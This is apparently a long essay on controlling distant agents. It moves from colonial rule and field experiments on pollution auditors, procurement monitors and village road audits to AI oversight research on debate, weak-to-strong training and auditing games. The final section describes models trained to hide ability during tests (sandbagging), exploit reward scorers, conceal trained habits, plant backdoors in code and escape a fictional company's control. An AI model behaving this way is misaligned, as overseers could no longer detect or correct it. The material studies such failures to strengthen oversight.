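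Some princes may have cared more about education than the British did. Travancore announced free primary schooling in 1817, and Baroda made primary schooling compulsory in 1892. The British did not pass a compulsory education act in the nearby Central Provinces until 1920. The princely states also collected more tax, 3.42 rupees per person in the 1890s compared with 2.47 in British India, but Iyer found that this did not explain the difference in facilities.

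Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with the later censuses of 2001 and 2011 and concluded that the gaps had closed. The table gives their estimates of the effect of direct rule on the share of villages with each facility, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the share was lower in directly ruled districts.

| Facility | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
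| Primary school | 0.0 | +3.3 | +5.4 |
| Middle school | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| High school | −6.8 | −4.2 | −8.1 |
| Primary health centre | −3.9 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Health subcentre | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

None of the 2001 or 2011 gaps in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in roads and middle schools does seem to have closed by 2011. But the gap in high schools was slightly larger than in 1991, and the gap in health centres had changed little. The estimates are too uncertain to show that these two gaps have closed. Iyer and Weir credit the improvement to Indian government programmes meant to give every area the same basic facilities. If they are right, a government that answered to these villagers as voters undid at least some of the damage within about fifty years.

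Other studies using the same division of India have reached mixed results, which depend partly on the outcome measured. Kundu and Vats (2021) found that investment was 8–10% lower in directly ruled areas, while Iyer and Weir cite research that found more private investment there, less inequality between castes, and better results on measures of women's empowerment.

### Landlords and cultivators

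In British India, officials had to decide who would be responsible for the land tax. In some districts they chose a landlord, who paid the government and set what his tenants owed him. In others they chose a village body or each individual cultivator, who received a record of rights that served as a legal title.

In *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, Banerjee and Iyer (2005) found that the landlord districts had lower farm investment and productivity after independence, and less investment in health and education. Landlords might have gained control where farming was already different, so Banerjee and Iyer used the date of conquest as an instrument. Officials who took over a district between 1820 and 1856 tended to avoid landlord systems because of the policy ideas of the time. After the rebellion of 1857, Britain wanted the support of large landlords and changed its approach.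 The weakness of this method is that the date of conquest could affect a district in many other ways, such as by determining how long it was under British rule.

Iyer and Weir extended the crop data to 2011 and found that yields in non-landlord districts were still about 20% higher from 1988 onward. But when they used the date of conquest as an instrument, only the advantage in wheat remained clear.

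The classification of districts is also in dispute. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2012), in *On the colonial origins of agricultural development in India*, argued that Banerjee and Iyer had miscoded the land system of the Central Provinces. After correcting the coding from archival records, they found no evidence that landlord systems had harmed later farm performance. Iyer and Weir's update does not resolve this dispute, because it uses the original study's land classifications.

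Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, raised a different objection. They found that non-landlord areas were already doing better before independence, whereas Banerjee and Iyer had found that the gap opened in the mid-1960s, when new seeds arrived and landlord districts were slower to adopt them. The land system may still have mattered, but this finding casts doubt on Banerjee and Iyer's explanation of how.

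If the effect is real, it may depend on what the centre was willing to punish. Iyer pointed out in her earlier study that a prince could lose his throne for misrule, while a landlord lost his position only if he failed to pay the government. Mistreating his tenants therefore did not put a landlord's position at risk.

### How companies and ministers controlled distant agents

The trading companies had the same problem as the Colonial Office and left good records of how they tried to solve it. Santhi Hejeebu's *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (2005) argues that letting employees trade for themselves within Asia helped the Company control them, because dismissed employees lost that privilege.

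Suppose a merchant in Calcutta earns £800 a year from permitted trade and expects to stay for ten more years. Ignoring interest, dismissal would cost him £8,000 in income that the Company does not have to pay. A fraud that brings him £2,000 is then worth attempting only if the chance of discovery is below one in four.

Hejeebu's evidence is about whether the Company's contracts protected the Company. The same private trade hurt the Indian merchants whom employees undercut in Bengal, so an agent could be loyal to the Company while ruining people around him.

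The Dutch East India Company officially banned most private trade by its employees. In a 1996 article on the decay of colonial control in the Dutch East Indies, the sociologist Julia Adams argued that the ban worked tolerably while employees had no other way to sell goods or send money home, but that threats from Amsterdam became much less effective once the growth of the English company gave them one. She compared very few companies, so it is hard to rule out other causes of the Dutch decline. Her argument still suggests that a punishment that works under a monopoly may fail once a rival appears.

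*The Agency Problem of Empire*, an unpublished draft by Hill, summarises Ann Carlos's research on two companies that used other methods. The fur-trading Hudson's Bay Company paid high salaries, searched cargoes and recruited mostly from the Orkney Islands so that its employees would share a culture. The Royal African Company, which bought and sold enslaved people, required guarantors to promise to pay as much as ten times an agent's salary if he cheated. Many of its agents died and hardly any survivors renewed their contracts, so the prospect of a long career did little to restrain them. Both companies wanted to protect their profits, and the Royal African Company's rules on the treatment of captives were meant to keep them saleable.

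Hill's own question is how the Colonial Office controlled its governors. It could have paid them so well that they feared dismissal, as Cornwallis had done with his collectors in India. Hill argues that if it did so, it should have needed to pay them less once the telegraph let it hear of misconduct and dismiss a governor sooner. The order in which colonies got the telegraph depended largely on where ships could lay the next stretch of cable, so the telegraph's arrival is a fairly good natural experiment.

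Using salaries from 1864 to 1910, Hill estimated that a telegraph connection lowered a governor's pay by about £34 a year, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Full governors on most continents earned well over £3,000. Pay was also higher in healthier colonies, where governors could expect longer careers and London should have needed a smaller premium. Hill concludes that high pay was not the main method of control.

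The test does not fully support the conclusion. Xu found that each governorship came with a fairly fixed salary, so the Colonial Office may have left salaries alone out of habit, even if the salaries did make governors fear dismissal. The test also does not measure whether governors behaved better once London could reach them quickly. A telegraph speeds up false reports as well as true ones. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape, sent misleading reports that the Zulu king was about to attack. The war that followed killed thousands of Zulus and cost Britain £4.9 million.

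After ruling out high pay, Hill argues that London mainly relied on giving power to settlers, who could watch the governor at close range. He expects permanent settlers to share London's aims well enough because they would want peace and stability. Nova Scotia gained control of its domestic policy in 1848, Victoria in 1855, New Zealand in 1856 and Natal in 1893. Hill lists these dates but does not test whether the change affected governors' conduct.

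The British government solved its problem with distant governors by handing oversight to the people indigenous communities most needed protection from. This was often a disaster for indigenous people, as it was in Port Phillip and New Zealand.

### Can such data detect good intentions?

None of these studies measures what officials wanted. Xu compares each governor's connected years with his own unconnected years in order to remove the effects of lasting differences between governors, including differences in character. If a humane governor collected 10% less tax in every colony he served, that difference would cancel out. Xu can therefore show that incentives mattered even when character stayed the same, but not that character didn't matter.

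Iyer's comparison cannot show why a prince built schools. He may have loved his subjects, feared deposition or expected to rule for thirty years, and the census would record the same schools in each case. Xu's data also cover a narrow range of intentions. Nearly every governor in them accepted that Britain should rule, so we could learn little from even a perfect study of them about an official who thought Britain should leave.

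A better test would need a record of each governor's sympathies from before his first appointment, such as letters or membership of an anti-slavery society, and outcomes that mattered to the people he governed. The annual reports that Xu digitised include births, deaths, schools and prices as well as revenue. Because governors were supposed to move after six years, a researcher could test whether colonies that happened to fall vacant when sympathetic governors were due to move had fewer deaths afterwards. But the death counts would come from forms that the governors themselves had to submit.

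## Field experiments with auditors, inspectors and officials

Xu's governors wrote the reports that London used to judge them, and their connections in the ministry were not randomly assigned. Field experiments can avoid both problems. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which officials or places work under a new rule, so those chosen should otherwise differ from the rest only by chance. Researchers can also measure the results themselves. The trials described here took place in self-governing countries and can't recreate foreign rule. But they can test particular conditions, such as who pays the overseer, that colonial reforms usually changed along with much else.

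### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the air and water, and reported to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors had to have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

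The low price of audits suggested that these safeguards were not working. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

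The researchers and the Board ran a two-year trial at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund raised for the study. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

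Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

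Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show a legal level at factories the researchers had assigned to the firm than at factories that had hired it. Each firm had the same training and character in both places, and a lottery had decided which factories were in which system, so the difference must come from the systems.

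The treated factories got every part of the new system, so the trial can't show which part mattered most. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but doing the work properly added about 26,000 in costs, so a typical auditor would have earned more by taking the fee and continuing to invent readings. The checks probably made that risky, as Tirole's model of bribed supervisors would predict. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, although the bonus was not randomly assigned.

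The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on one scale. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average factory was releasing 191, and the legal limit was 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

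Almost all of the reduction came from the factories that polluted most, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the Board was much more likely to act on extreme violations than on small ones. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the factory with closure or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. More honest audits therefore helped people living near the factories only where the Board was prepared to act on them.

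### Choosing where to look

The Board also had its own inspectors, and had previously decided which factories they visited. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at a random half of about 960 factories and required the Board to assign the extra visits by lot.

In a working version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues report that factories assigned extra random inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But these factories complied only slightly more often, and the Board was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, those emitting more than five times the limit. Before the trial, the Board already concentrated on the factories it suspected. Half the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra visits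 were random, so they mostly went to factories where there was little to find.

Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the trial and estimated that visits the Board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it deserves less confidence than the direct results. They also found that the Board still had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

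The two Gujarat trials seem to disagree about lotteries because they used them for different purposes. One assigned auditors by lot, so factories could no longer pick lenient ones, as they had been doing. The other chose factories for inspection by lot, replacing the Board's own choices, which had been fairly good. Inspectors who choose where to go can avoid a friend's factory, but in Gujarat the knowledge behind the Board's choices apparently did more good than any such favouritism did harm.

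### When the checker causes the delay

Government offices in Punjab, Pakistan, employ officers to buy supplies such as paper and printer ink. A separate accounting office monitors them and must approve each purchase before paying the supplier. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested the effect of shifting some of this power from the monitors to the officers. Their trial covered 600 officers in 26 districts. Some got more freedom, including cash they could spend without prior approval. Others could earn bonuses for good buying, some got both, and the rest continued as before.

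Freedom alone lowered prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, probably because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for payment.

Bandiera and colleagues found that bonuses had the opposite pattern, doing little unless the officer's monitor approved purchases without delay. A bonus gives an officer a reason to bargain, but that is not much use if the monitor will keep the supplier waiting anyway. Whether to trust an official thus depended on the official above him. In a 2019 draft, Bandiera and colleagues explain that monitors are also agents with problems of their own, so a government that adds a monitor has to ask who will control him.

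Mill wanted the home government to keep a veto over its administrators, but the Punjab results show that an official who can block a decision may do harm simply by being slow. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the trial, concludes that approvals in advance probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends rigorous audits afterwards instead. That advice goes beyond the trial, which did not compare strict later audits with lax ones. Later audits also suit some decisions better than others. The government can discipline an officer who overpaid for ink, and perhaps recover the money, but an audit a year later does not help a family that an official wrongly evicted.

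### What supervisors know

Paraguay's government employed more than 800 extension agents to give farming advice to some 80,000 farmers. According to the International Growth Centre, an economics research organisation, agents had to travel hundreds of kilometres a week, and each supervisor was responsible for several of them. Supervisors therefore often did not know whether an agent had visited anyone. The government decided to give agents mobile phones that recorded their location.

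Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, used the introduction of these phones to find out how much supervisors knew that the ministry did not. The trial covered 182 agents, who served about 14,560 farmers. The researchers asked supervisors which of their agents should get a phone first, then assigned the phones by lottery. This let them see whether the agents the supervisors had prioritized responded more to getting a phone than the others did.

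On average, giving an agent a tracking phone raised the chance that a farmer had received a visit in the previous week by about six percentage points, or roughly a fifth. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the phones had a larger effect on the agents whom supervisors had put first on their lists. Supervisors could have used the lists to spare their friends from tracking, but if any did, it was not common enough to make the lists useless.

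The ministry would not always gain by leaving the choice to supervisors. A supervisor's knowledge of his staff can help decide which three of his ten agents should get phones, but it is no use if the ministry buys phones for all ten. It is also less useful if the ministry can predict from its own records who will respond. In the canal example, a centre delegated only if the officer's knowledge outweighed the conflict between them. Here the conflict seems to have been small, and the value of delegating depended on how much the ministry could do without the supervisors.

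### Government auditors or villagers?

None of these trials gave the people affected the job of overseeing. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared oversight by the people affected with government audits. The trial covered 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each building a road under a national programme with World Bank support. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated how much stone, sand and gravel each road contained, and worked out what it should have cost. If a village claimed to have spent 100 million rupiah on a road that cost 72 million, 28% of the money was missing.

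In Olken's experiment with village road projects in Indonesia, officials in about half the villages learned before building began that a government audit was certain, rather than the usual 4% chance. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, reports that the share of missing money fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. The auditors came from the agency that normally monitored the programme, which many people considered corrupt. So even overseers whom many people distrusted did some good when officials knew they were coming, though nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared. Olken also found that officials in audited villages gave more of the road work to their relatives, which an audit of the accounts was less likely to catch.

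In other villages, Olken tried to involve residents by having organisers send out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. In some villages, they also handed out anonymous comment forms. On average, this made little difference. Less money went missing from wages, but not from materials, which made up three quarters of the spending. A labourer knows if he has not received his wages, and he has a strong reason to complain. Hardly anyone can see that a road has too little gravel under it, and each household loses only a little, so people tend to leave the complaining to others. The forms reduced losses only when schools distributed them, which kept them out of the hands of village officials.

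In a reanalysis, *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) separated the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. Involving residents greatly reduced missing money in villages that expected no audit, but had no effect in those that expected one. They argue that villagers make less effort when they believe a competent authority is already watching. Dividing an old data set in new ways can produce patterns that arose by chance, so the finding needs to be tested in a fresh trial. If the finding is right, an expert overseer can make the affected people less vigilant, which would leave them worse off than before if the centre later loses interest and withdraws the expert.

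The Indonesian audits also worked partly through the villagers. The auditors' findings went to an open village meeting, and J-PAL notes that officials responded to their private incentives. Audits reduced theft most where the village head would soon face re-election. Villagers could not have measured the gravel themselves, but they could use the auditors' findings when deciding whether to vote the head out. Expert evidence was more useful in these villages because the governed had a vote, whereas Mill tends to treat rule by experts and responsibility to the governed as alternatives.

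### The Ugandan clinics

Two trials in Uganda bear more directly on Mill's claim that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, worked with 50 rural health clinics in nine districts. For half of them, local organisations prepared a report card on the clinic's performance and held meetings where villagers and staff agreed on what should improve and how the villagers would check. A year later, these clinics were treating about 20% more outpatients than the others. Young children living nearby weighed more, and deaths of children under five were about a third lower.

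This was a surprising result for a programme of a few meetings and a report card. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tested a very similar programme at 376 clinics in 16 districts and followed more than 14,000 households. The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction improved modestly, but people did not use the clinics more, and child mortality did not fall. The researchers also found no signs that villagers' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment. They tested the two main parts of the programme separately, mobilising villagers with information and bringing them together with staff, and the results did not change the overall findings.

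The larger trial deserves more weight. The first had only 25 clinics in each group, so a few unusual ones could have moved the average a long way, and a large first result often shrinks when somebody repeats the study. The trials were also about ten years apart, and Ugandan children's health had improved between them, so villagers may have had less to put right. In a follow-up, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (2017), Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson found that the gains at the original clinics had lasted for several years. A version of the programme without the report card had no effect, which suggests that villagers needed facts about the clinic as well as a meeting.

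The disappointing results do not refute Mill, because neither programme made the clinics responsible to the villagers in his sense. Villagers could question a nurse who had missed work, but only the government could dismiss her or cut her pay. The larger trial is stronger evidence against a weaker and more popular idea, that an authority can keep all the power and still get much the same benefits by giving people information and a hearing. A fairer test of Mill's claim would let villagers in randomly chosen districts decide whether to renew a nurse's contract.

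### What the centre wanted

In these trials, the same overseers and officials often behaved differently when their circumstances changed. The Gujarat audit firms reported more honestly when the factories did not hire them, and a suspect Indonesian agency reduced theft once its visits were certain. This supports the view that experts serve other people well only under particular conditions. The trials provide little evidence on how much character matters, because none of them randomly assigned kinder or abler overseers.

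The researchers also chose outcomes that somebody could measure. An engineering college could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instruments. Nobody could have checked the colonial officer's judgement that a land settlement would still be fair in twenty years, so nobody could have paid him for accuracy. An AI evaluator faces the same difficulty whenever a model's work is too complicated for anyone available to judge.

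A more serious limit is that the centre agreed to all of these experiments and usually stood to gain from the truth. Cheaper ink saved Punjab's government money, and honest accounts gave Indonesia more road for the same budget. In the earlier village example, by contrast, the treasury would lose 50 rupees if its officer proved that the rent was too high. The New South Wales legislative council wanted to get rid of Port Phillip's protectors altogether, so it would probably not have paid anyone to check whether they were reporting every killing.

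Gujarat comes closest to a case of a reluctant centre. Before the trial, the Board gave most audit reports only a formal review because it did not believe them. Manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the Board never used them. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) recounts that the High Court refused in 2010 and ordered the Board to act on the reports so that they did not "collect dust in the archives". But the Board had itself sought out researchers in 2009 to help reform the system, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Its leaders wanted better audits and a court was pressing them to use the results, whereas few colonial overseers had either advantage.

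The reform continued after the trial. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and factories have paid a fixed price. According to J-PAL, this means that neither the factories nor the Board can choose who audits whom. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor, as AI companies usually do. The researchers warned that the trial's results might fade over time, for example if the colleges that repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

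In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. They require random assignment of auditors and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the projects they examine, but leave the fee and payment method to later government guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. If a registered auditor and a government official report different things about the same factory, the official's report is final, so the government can still overrule an auditor who is independent of the factory.

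## Experiments in which weaker overseers supervise stronger AI

Engineers could check Gujarat's auditors by repeating their readings, but overseers of AI often have no such check. The evaluator of the hospital program could read every line and still not know whether the program was safe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also argues that even an expert would find it very difficult to directly judge the full output of an AI agent, which carries out long tasks on its own.

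Using an AI judge does not by itself solve the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of how models solve hard science problems, found that AI judges overlook faults in solutions to problems beyond their own ability, so most of their remaining errors are missed faults. Such a judge will tend to report no faults in the work that is hardest to check.

Researchers can still measure the problem by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. In one common design, called sandwiching, a non-expert supervises a model on a task the non-expert can't fully check. An expert who took no part in the work then scores the result, as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains. An oversight method is useful to the extent that it brings the non-expert's results closer to those the expert would have achieved as supervisor.

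### The main methods

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments over several rounds, and a weaker judge picks the winner. For example, one copy might claim that a hospital's program is safe, and the other might point to a line that accepts any password on Sundays. The judge might never have found that line among ten thousand, but can check it. In theory, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, perfect debaters would let a judge with limited time settle questions far too large to work through alone. Proponents hope that real debaters will also find it harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

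Critique is a shorter version, in which one model answers, another looks for faults, and the judge decides. Decomposition divides a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check. A model learns to combine the parts, and the improved model then helps people check harder tasks. Decomposition works badly if the fault lies in how the parts fit together. For example, each function in the hospital program might be harmless alone, but two of them together might let an intruder in.

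In weak-to-strong training, the overseer instead supplies the training examples. A weak model labels a set of questions, getting some wrong, and a strong model trains on those labels rather than the true answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes this procedure formally. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak labels, it has recovered half of the gap. It can outperform the weak model because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly specify the task.

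The first results were mixed. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read. People were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% without one. But part of that gain came from debaters quoting the hidden story, and other researchers found much smaller gains, or none, when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which had been released four years earlier. GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model on language tasks. But when it was trained to predict which answers people prefer, it closed little of the gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

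Later work on weak-to-strong training has tried to identify which labels to trust, as *Trust Functions* (2026) does before training begins. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) again used GPT-2 as the teacher. An established version of the method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions but −11% on a set of yes-or-no questions, so on the latter the strong model did worse than its teacher. Using the weak labels selectively raised these figures to 65% and 15%. A strong model can ignore scattered mistakes, but a mistake the teacher makes every time looks like part of the task.

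### How does success fall as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the capability gap. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight, and they rated both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

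p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins half its games against an opponent with an equal rating, and about one in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Each model received one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model was too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game.

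| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gained more from general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

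The overseer's win rates in debate and the wargame are not directly comparable, even though the debate rate was five times as high, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the debates, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. Debate's real advantage was that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the code game, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. More capable opponents produced working flaws more often, but they were no better at hiding them.

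The predictions assume chained oversight, in which a trusted weak system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. For example, suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system, and ability helps both sides equally. Against a system 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and the overseer wins half the time. If it first checks a system halfway between, it has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time. The intermediate system has the same odds against the strongest one. Both checks must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. With four links, it falls to 52% because more checks can fail. If the game favours neither side, chaining lowers the chance of success from 9% with a single check to less than 6% with two links.

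The success rates in the table already use the best number of links for each game, and they were estimated from lines fitted to the ratings rather than observed directly. They also treat the outcome at each link as independent and assume that a system that passes its check will oversee honestly. Adding a monitor in Punjab raised the problem of who would control him, and the same problem arises at every link in a chain of AI overseers.

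The games are also crude. The models were following instructions to deceive, and in the wargame another AI system narrated the story and decided whether the escape had worked. I would not plan a real system around the 13.5% or the 9.4%. The same gap in general ability puts the overseer at a much greater disadvantage in some tasks than in others, and this finding is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

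### Searching a model for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and another group has to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to reward good answers. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed.

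This supports inspection less strongly than it seems to, because there were only four teams and the training data included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. A real company's files might not describe a model's flaws so explicitly.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result. A team mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute examined five models. Opponents had trained two of them to hide some of their ability during tests. After 160 hours of work, the auditors judged only one model correctly. They accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding ability. Wider access and another 80 hours raised the score to two out of five, still below the average for guessing. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The opponents also set out to mislead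 the auditors, and models that learned to underperform by accident might be easier to catch.

The auditors did better at restoring hidden ability than at telling which models had hidden it. An overseer who can't identify the culprit may still be able to apply a remedy to everyone, if it requires few resources and does no harm.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator to repeat the game thousands of times. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 hidden habits, trained in by one of four methods. One model favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another grew drastically more excitable as a conversation went on. All of them had also learned not to admit the habit. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

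The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the model were less useful. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. On the hardest group of models, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

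Sheshadri and colleagues read the investigator's records to see why better tools often failed to help. The investigator sometimes ignored a useful tool, followed false leads from a tool, or misread the evidence it had. For example, it received summaries that directly described the growing excitement but concluded that the model was flattering its users. The League's Commission similarly misread its evidence when it took 8,000 Samoan signatures to be the work of a few agitators.

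A capability gap can't explain these results, because the investigator was probably more capable than the models it examined. They show that finding an unknown fault is hard even for a capable auditor. A less capable one would presumably do worse.

### When does a critic help?

The auditors had to think of the right question themselves, but a critic can do that for a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave five weak judges stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Each judge first heard only the model defending its own answer. Then it also heard a critic, a copy of the strong model that was free to agree or disagree.

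In three of the five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash a good deal when it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Flash alone solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and Pro alone solved 62.5%.

In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself once the critic had given its view. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge treats objections as claims to check. An input that makes a program fail is evidence the judge can check, like the officer's survey book in the canal example. But the study covered only five pairings, and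 the critic had no reason to mislead the judge. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough when the answer is easy to test.

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single test does, because it reinforces whatever the judge approves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

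Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is known as reward hacking. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. That gain is small, but with the critic, accuracy also no longer fell after its peak. This matters more in practice, since a developer who doesn't have the answers can't tell when to stop training.

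The critic also needed limits. In early trials its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every case because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, a critic that exploits the judge is probably the normal result, and a separate group that trained debaters in 2026 did find critics winning with spurious objections. Without the true answers, a critic that wins slightly too often would be much harder to detect than one that wins nearly every case.

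### People as judges

In most of these experiments the judge is another AI system. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a short exchange and chose again.

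Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, though about four in ten still chose the false one. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference between the two groups is weak evidence for debate. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, the debate group happened to start lower, and the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance.

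Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read a debate and then voted, with more confident voters given more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Mill thought that a public ignorant of India would usually intervene in the wrong place, but much of what that public heard came from one side. These voters were also ignorant of the subject, and hearing both sides made them better than chance, though still far from reliable.

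Debate did not consistently help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a lone judge with the wrong one. In panels of different models, lone judges gave in more often when they were wrong. Like officers who all sat the same examination, copies of one model are unlikely to correct a mistake that most of them share.

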